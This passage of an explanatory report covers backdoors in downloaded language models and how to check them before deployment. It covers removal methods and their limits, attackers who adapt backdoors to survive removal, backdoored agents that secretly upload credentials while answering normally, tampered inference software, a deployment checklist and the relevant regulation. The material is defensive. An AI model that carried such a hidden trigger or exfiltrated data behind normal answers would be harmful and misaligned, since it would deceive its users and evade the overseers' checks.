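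The original action fully survived the planting of the dummy in some cases, but never when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. This pattern may not hold for real attacks, because the researchers had trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. All triggers of one type shared the same phrase, which probably made it easier for the dummy to take over.

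An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, planting a dummy backdoor erased only about 36% of them. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and removed that backdoor, another backdoor was almost gone too in 52 of 60 measurements. Removing the internet-address backdoor weakened the others least.

One model behaved normally after the treatment but still had signs of the original trigger in its middle layers. Restoring normal behavior evidently did not require erasing every trace of the backdoor, though this does not show that the backdoor could return.

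### Testing a removal without the trigger

Measuring any of these success rates requires knowing the trigger. Researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they can count how often it works before and after treatment. A downloader who never saw the bad behavior before treatment learns almost nothing from not seeing it afterward.

Some methods also use information that a downloader would not have. DeCNIP keeps a string only if it works at least 90% as well as the original trigger, whose success rate a downloader cannot measure. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal. A user could plant dummies for several goals, but this would take more work and might damage the model. The attacker could still have chosen a goal the user did not cover.

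The published tests also cover few kinds of backdoor, and nobody has a representative sample of real attackers' backdoors to test against. Iwahana and colleagues measured each success rate with 99 harmful requests. Even if a backdoor failed on all 99, its true success rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. More requests would narrow that range but would not show how often a different backdoor succeeds.

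Fragments of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, which complicates the test. In the critical-neuron study, a backdoored Llama-2-7B answered 35 of 50 harmful requests when they contained the trigger "BadMagic", 33 with "BadMag" and 18 with "Magic". After a removal, a tester who knows the trigger should therefore try fragments of it as well as the full trigger. The full trigger is still needed because adversarial training can leave a model that responds to it but ignores the fragments.

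### Attackers who expect the removal

As with scanners, an attacker can adapt a backdoor to the published removal methods before uploading the model. Chen and colleagues tested one such attack on Lethe. The attacker trained a clean model and subtracted its weights from the backdoored model, to cancel the effect of a later merge. After Lethe, the backdoor in Llama-2 worked 15% of the time, up from 3% without this preparation. Lethe still removed most of the backdoor, but other attackers may find better strategies.

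Iwahana and colleagues did not test attacks designed against their method. They point out that the defender has some advantage because the attacker cannot control what happens after the upload. But an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose internal changes do not resemble those of likely dummies. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 attack designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning by making the backdoor's training updates point the same way as those from clean data.

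Fine-tuning a model to remove a backdoor could also activate hidden behavior. Gloaguen and colleagues built models that misbehaved only after a user had fine-tuned them.

### Replacing the model

If *p* is the chance that a model has a backdoor and *r* is the chance that a method would remove it, the chance that a backdoor remains is

*p*(1 − *r*).

Suppose a scanner flags a model, and the user, unable to confirm or rule out a backdoor, estimates the chance of one at 50%. Even a method that removes 95% of backdoors would leave a 2.5% risk. If one in 1,000 models from a trusted source has a backdoor, replacing the model with one from that source leaves a 0.1% risk. The 95% figure is also optimistic, because a method may work less well on an unknown backdoor than on published ones.

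A suspect file is easy to replace when it is only a converted copy. Someone who doubts a stranger's quantized copy of QwQ-32B can download Qwen's own quantized version or quantize the original weights.

Replacing a suspect fine-tuned model can be practical if the user has the training data. Chen and colleagues needed 20 to 35 minutes of training to repair a model, while fully fine-tuning the suspect model took more than 150 minutes. Fine-tuning a trusted base model on the same data should take about as long, so repair would save roughly two hours. Their repair method requires a trusted base model and some clean data, so a user who can apply it already has most of what they need to train a replacement.

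Repair makes more sense when the user cannot get the data that gave the model its special abilities, or when the user knows the trigger and can test the result. Most organizations cannot afford to pretrain a replacement for a suspect base model, but they can switch to a different developer's model and repeat their own fine-tuning. Switching costs far less than pretraining but still leaves them dependent on the new developer.

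## What should be checked before a downloaded model is deployed, and what do official rules require?

Before deploying a downloaded model, a company should check where the files came from, what they contain and how the exact copy behaves. It should then limit what the model can do, in case the checks missed something. Official texts recommend most of these steps, but hardly any law requires them of a company that only downloads and runs a model.

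Suppose a company wants an AI agent that answers staff questions by searching internal files. An engineer has found a 9-billion-parameter chat model that a volunteer converted to a 4-bit GGUF copy. The copy is about 5 gigabytes, while the 16-bit original is 18. The engineer shares the work with a security analyst and the manager responsible for the internal files.

### Choosing and pinning the files

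The engineer starts at the original developer's website and follows its link to the developer's account on the hub. The converter's page should name a model from that account as its base, spelled the same way. The engineer should stop if the account name is one letter off, if the developer doesn't list the base model, or if the page tells users to run a script. In March 2026, New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and seven partner agencies issued joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which advises organizations to prefer trusted sources but treat everything from the web as untrusted.

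The engineer then pins the hash of one commit and downloads that version. The analyst downloads it again on another machine, computes the SHA-256 hash of every file in both copies and compares them. The analyst rejects the download if any hash differs, and otherwise stores the files in the company's registry of approved model versions, which NCSC-NZ also recommends keeping. Production machines load models only from this registry and do not start a model whose hash has changed.

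Next, the analyst looks for a signature. If it is invalid, or the signer doesn't match an identity the company recorded beforehand, the process ends. A missing signature is harder to judge. CoSAI suggests automatically rejecting models without proper attestations, but so few models on public hubs are signed that this would probably exclude most converted copies.

If the company accepts an unsigned copy, it should record why. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, similarly requires an organization that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to compensate.

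### Inspecting the files and loading them in isolation

The analyst examines the files before anyone loads them. The company accepts weights, settings, a tokenizer and a template. It refuses pickle files and Python code, so it doesn't have to rely on scanners that can miss malicious code. The header of a GGUF file gives the position and size of each block of weights, so the analyst can calculate where the last block ends. The file fails the check if it contains anything after that point except a little padding. The Mir2k models had a Windows program after the last block.

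The analyst also extracts the template from the downloaded file and compares it line by line with the developer's version. Converters sometimes correct mistakes in templates, so the analyst has to explain each difference. The file would fail this check if its template had a condition that adds text only when a message contains certain words. Comparing a sample of the weights with the original would reveal a completely different model but could miss a small edit.

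The analyst first loads the model in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection and no real passwords. The machine runs the same inference software (the program that loads the weights and generates text) that the company will use in production. The analyst records which programs start, which files they open and whether anything tries to connect to the network, then compares this record with one from a model the company has already approved. An attempted connection counts as a failure even though it cannot succeed. A clean record doesn't rule out malicious code that waits until after the test to act.

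### Behavioral tests and approval

The engineer writes 200 typical tasks, such as finding the travel policy, and lists the tool calls each one needs. The engineer runs the tasks on the quantized copy, with the instructions, settings and tools planned for production, and then on the original full-precision model to see which mistakes came from the conversion. ETSI also requires organizations to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

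The engineer then repeats every task five times, each time changing one circumstance: the date, the user's location, the user's department, the language or the name of a folder. This adds 1,000 runs. The test folder contains a fake password file that no task requires. If the agent opens that file or makes any other call outside the list, it fails, regardless of its written answer. The SilentCall agents gave normal answers while uploading credentials, so they would have passed a test based only on their answers.

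If the 1,000 runs were independent and none failed, the true failure rate on similar tasks would be below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The real limit is somewhat higher because the runs are variations on only 200 tasks. This limit does not apply to a trigger that none of the runs contained. The analyst can also use a backdoor scanner, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

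The manager makes the final decision with the analyst, because the engineer has an interest in seeing the model approved. They compare the test record with the planned use, including the file hashes, software versions and folders the agent can read. They send the request back if an entry is missing or if the agent would have a permission that no task needed.

Organizations may also have to narrow their plans for using an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote, advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A manager following that advice would give the agent a copy of a folder of manuals and policies, and leave out contracts and personnel records.

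### Why in-house conversion is safer

The company could avoid several of these problems by downloading the developer's original files and quantizing them itself. It would then not matter whether the volunteer was dishonest, had lost control of the account or was an impostor. The company would use the developer's template, and no stranger could append data to the GGUF file or edit the weights during conversion. If the developer signs the originals, the company can check that signature and then sign its own copy for internal use.

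The official guidance that comes closest to supporting in-house conversion is NCSC-NZ's advice on reproducible builds, in which a user assembles the final model from published components and verifies the result. Converting in-house requires a larger download and some staff time, and the resulting copy may be slightly less accurate than one made by a skilled converter with good calibration data.

The company still has to trust the conversion program and the developer. Quantizing the model in-house does not remove a backdoor learned in training and can activate a dormant one, so the company has to run its behavioral tests on the converted copy.

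Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list defenses for each type of attacker, such as signed files and isolated loading against someone who tampers with a model. The table rates the checks in the example. "Stops" means the check blocks the attack if the company carries it out properly and acts on the result.

| Attack | Source and signer | Pinned hash | File and template inspection | Isolated loading | Behavioral tests | In-house conversion |
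|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account imitating a known converter | Stops | Cannot see | May catch | May catch | May catch | Stops |
| Upload from the converter's stolen account | May catch | Cannot see | May catch | May catch | May catch | Stops |
| File replaced on the hub after approval | May catch | Stops | Cannot see unless repeated | Cannot see unless repeated | Cannot see unless repeated | Stops |
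| Pickle or Python code added by the converter | Cannot see | Cannot see | Stops | May catch | Cannot see | Stops |
| Template poisoned by the converter | Cannot see | Cannot see | May catch | Cannot see | May catch | Stops |
| Weights edited by the converter | Cannot see | Cannot see | May catch | Cannot see | May catch | Stops |
| Backdoor from the original training | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | May catch | Cannot see |
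| Backdoor in the original that appears after quantization | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | May catch | Cannot see |
| Tampered inference software | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see | May catch | May catch | Cannot see |

### Limiting the damage from what the checks miss

An agent with a hidden backdoor can do little harm if it cannot send data out, change important files or run arbitrary commands. A company deploying an agent should block all outbound network connections by default and allow only those the job requires. A SilentCall agent would still try to upload credentials, but the upload would fail and leave a record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring human approval before an agent opens an outbound network connection or deletes critical records.

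The agent should also have narrow tools. A tool that searches one folder and returns text is much safer than one that runs any command. The software around the model has to enforce this limit, because a backdoored model can ignore a written instruction. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies about AI coding tools, found that most proposed defenses rely on a model's judgment, while the risks grow with the authority people give the agent.

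Permissions need checking at every call. The agencies describe an agent that kept using a permission granted at startup after an attacker had taken over one of its components. They also warn about a "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own broad access to do something the person asking isn't allowed to do. In the example, the search tool should return only files that the employee asking can open.

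The company should log every tool call with its arguments, its result and the hash of the model that made it. The agencies suggest comparing what an agent reports with what it did, which would expose a hidden upload. The agent must not be able to change the log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because it has write access to the whole system.

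Blocking an action in advance is more reliable than noticing it later, because logs can be very long and an agent can act faster than people can read them. The agencies also recommend starting with little autonomy, increasing it gradually and keeping a way to return to an earlier working version.

The engineer reruns the tasks after every conversion, new adapter or template change, even if the base model is already in the registry. If the agent gets a new tool or folder, the manager has to decide whether the old test results still justify its access.

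### Tampering with the inference software

An attacker can control a model's output without touching its files by changing the software that runs it. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into pictures. The researchers replaced the function that supplies the random numbers, as a malicious software package could, so that the program always started from noise they had chosen.

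When the user entered the prompt the attackers had anticipated, the program reproduced the attackers' chosen image exactly in all 100 trials. With other prompts, the output only partly resembled that image, scoring 0.22 to 0.28 for similarity, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for unrelated random images. The model file stayed identical to the official release, so a hash or signature check on it would have passed.

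You et al. did not test language models. But the software that runs a language model assembles the prompt, selects each token and passes on tool calls, so a tampered version could change any of these.

Checks on the model cannot detect the attack, but a company that knows the correct hash of the software package could find the change, so the paper's description of the attack as "inherently undetectable" is too strong. The proposed defense, a hardware source of random numbers, protects only one function, and an attacker who can already replace parts of the program could probably interfere with the new source as well.

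A more general defense is to treat the inference software like the model, by pinning the version of every library, installing from an internal copy and testing updates on an isolated machine. NCSC-NZ recommends checking AI software with hashes and signatures, and cites a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. The agencies go further in their advice on agents, asking for cryptographic attestation that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code.

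None of this helps if the approved release was already malicious, so the network block should run on a separate machine that the inference software cannot change.

### Guidance and standards

The agencies' guidance and the ETSI standard are not laws, and neither are two publications from NIST, the U.S. standards institute. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems and gives them standard names and codes. The March 2026 guidance uses these codes, so a company can look up NIST's definition of each risk in the guidance. NIST's 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI recommends that organizations verify the integrity and origin of a model they acquire, and scan and test it before use.

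The March guidance usefully recommends file formats that hold only weights and warns that a hash check does not reveal changes made before publication. Its suggestion to prune, compress or fine-tune a model before use, to disrupt hidden malware or poisoning, is more doubtful. This may work against malware stored in the weights, but it could also activate a dormant backdoor, so the company would have to retest the model afterward.

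The guidance also cites joint reporting on AI data security as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name an incident. Without more detail, readers can't judge how common such attacks are or whether any affected a released model.

ETSI's standard uses stricter wording. It says developers "shall" release hashes of model components and document how they obtained public training data. They should record at least the web address and the time of collection, so that they can later check whether a reported attack affected their data. Organizations that run models must log actions and grant an AI system only the permissions it needs.

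These requirements bind a company only if it chooses to follow the standard or if a contract or regulator requires it to. According to the standard, some of its provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. Wired-Gov reports that the British government will update its own voluntary code to match the standard.

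### The EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but most of its relevant duties fall on developers. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license do not need to provide the documentation if the weights and information about the model's design and use are public, but they still have to publish the summary. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. Developers of those models must also provide adequate cybersecurity.

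The exemption makes sense for ordinary transparency but does little about backdoors, because public weights can contain hidden ones. A summary of the training data is also far too general to reveal 250 poisoned documents.

The Act comes closest to requiring checks on downloaded models in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Providers of these systems must, where appropriate, guard against the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. An open-source license does not exempt a high-risk system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

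The company's file-search agent would probably not be high-risk, but it could become so if the personnel department used it to compare candidates. ETSI notes that an organization running an AI system can count as a "deployer" under the Act and, if it changes the system, also as a "provider", which has more duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026, and to meet most of its other rules from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must take reasonable care that third-party components, including free and open-source ones, do not make the product insecure.

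The Act exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity and places lighter duties on organizations that support such software. A volunteer who shares a converted model would therefore usually have no obligations, but a company that sold a product containing the model would be responsible for its security. It is less clear whether a file of weights published on its own counts as software. The company in the example does not sell its agent, so the Act would apply to its software suppliers but probably not to the company itself.

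### How many organizations check their models

There is little good evidence of how many organizations carry out these checks. NCSC-NZ mentions a survey in which most organizations had experienced AI-related data leaks, and research in which several had been victims of data poisoning. Neither finding shows how many organizations verify models, and NCSC-NZ does not name the surveys, their sponsors or the number of respondents. CoSAI, whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, writes that leading companies are already adopting model signing, but gives no figures.

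Checking appears to be uncommon, though the evidence is indirect. Few publishers sign their models, and Nguyen and colleagues found thousands of models with public security warnings in the code of software projects. But public code and hubs do not show what companies do internally. A company might download an unsigned model and test it carefully, or copy a signed one without checking the signature.
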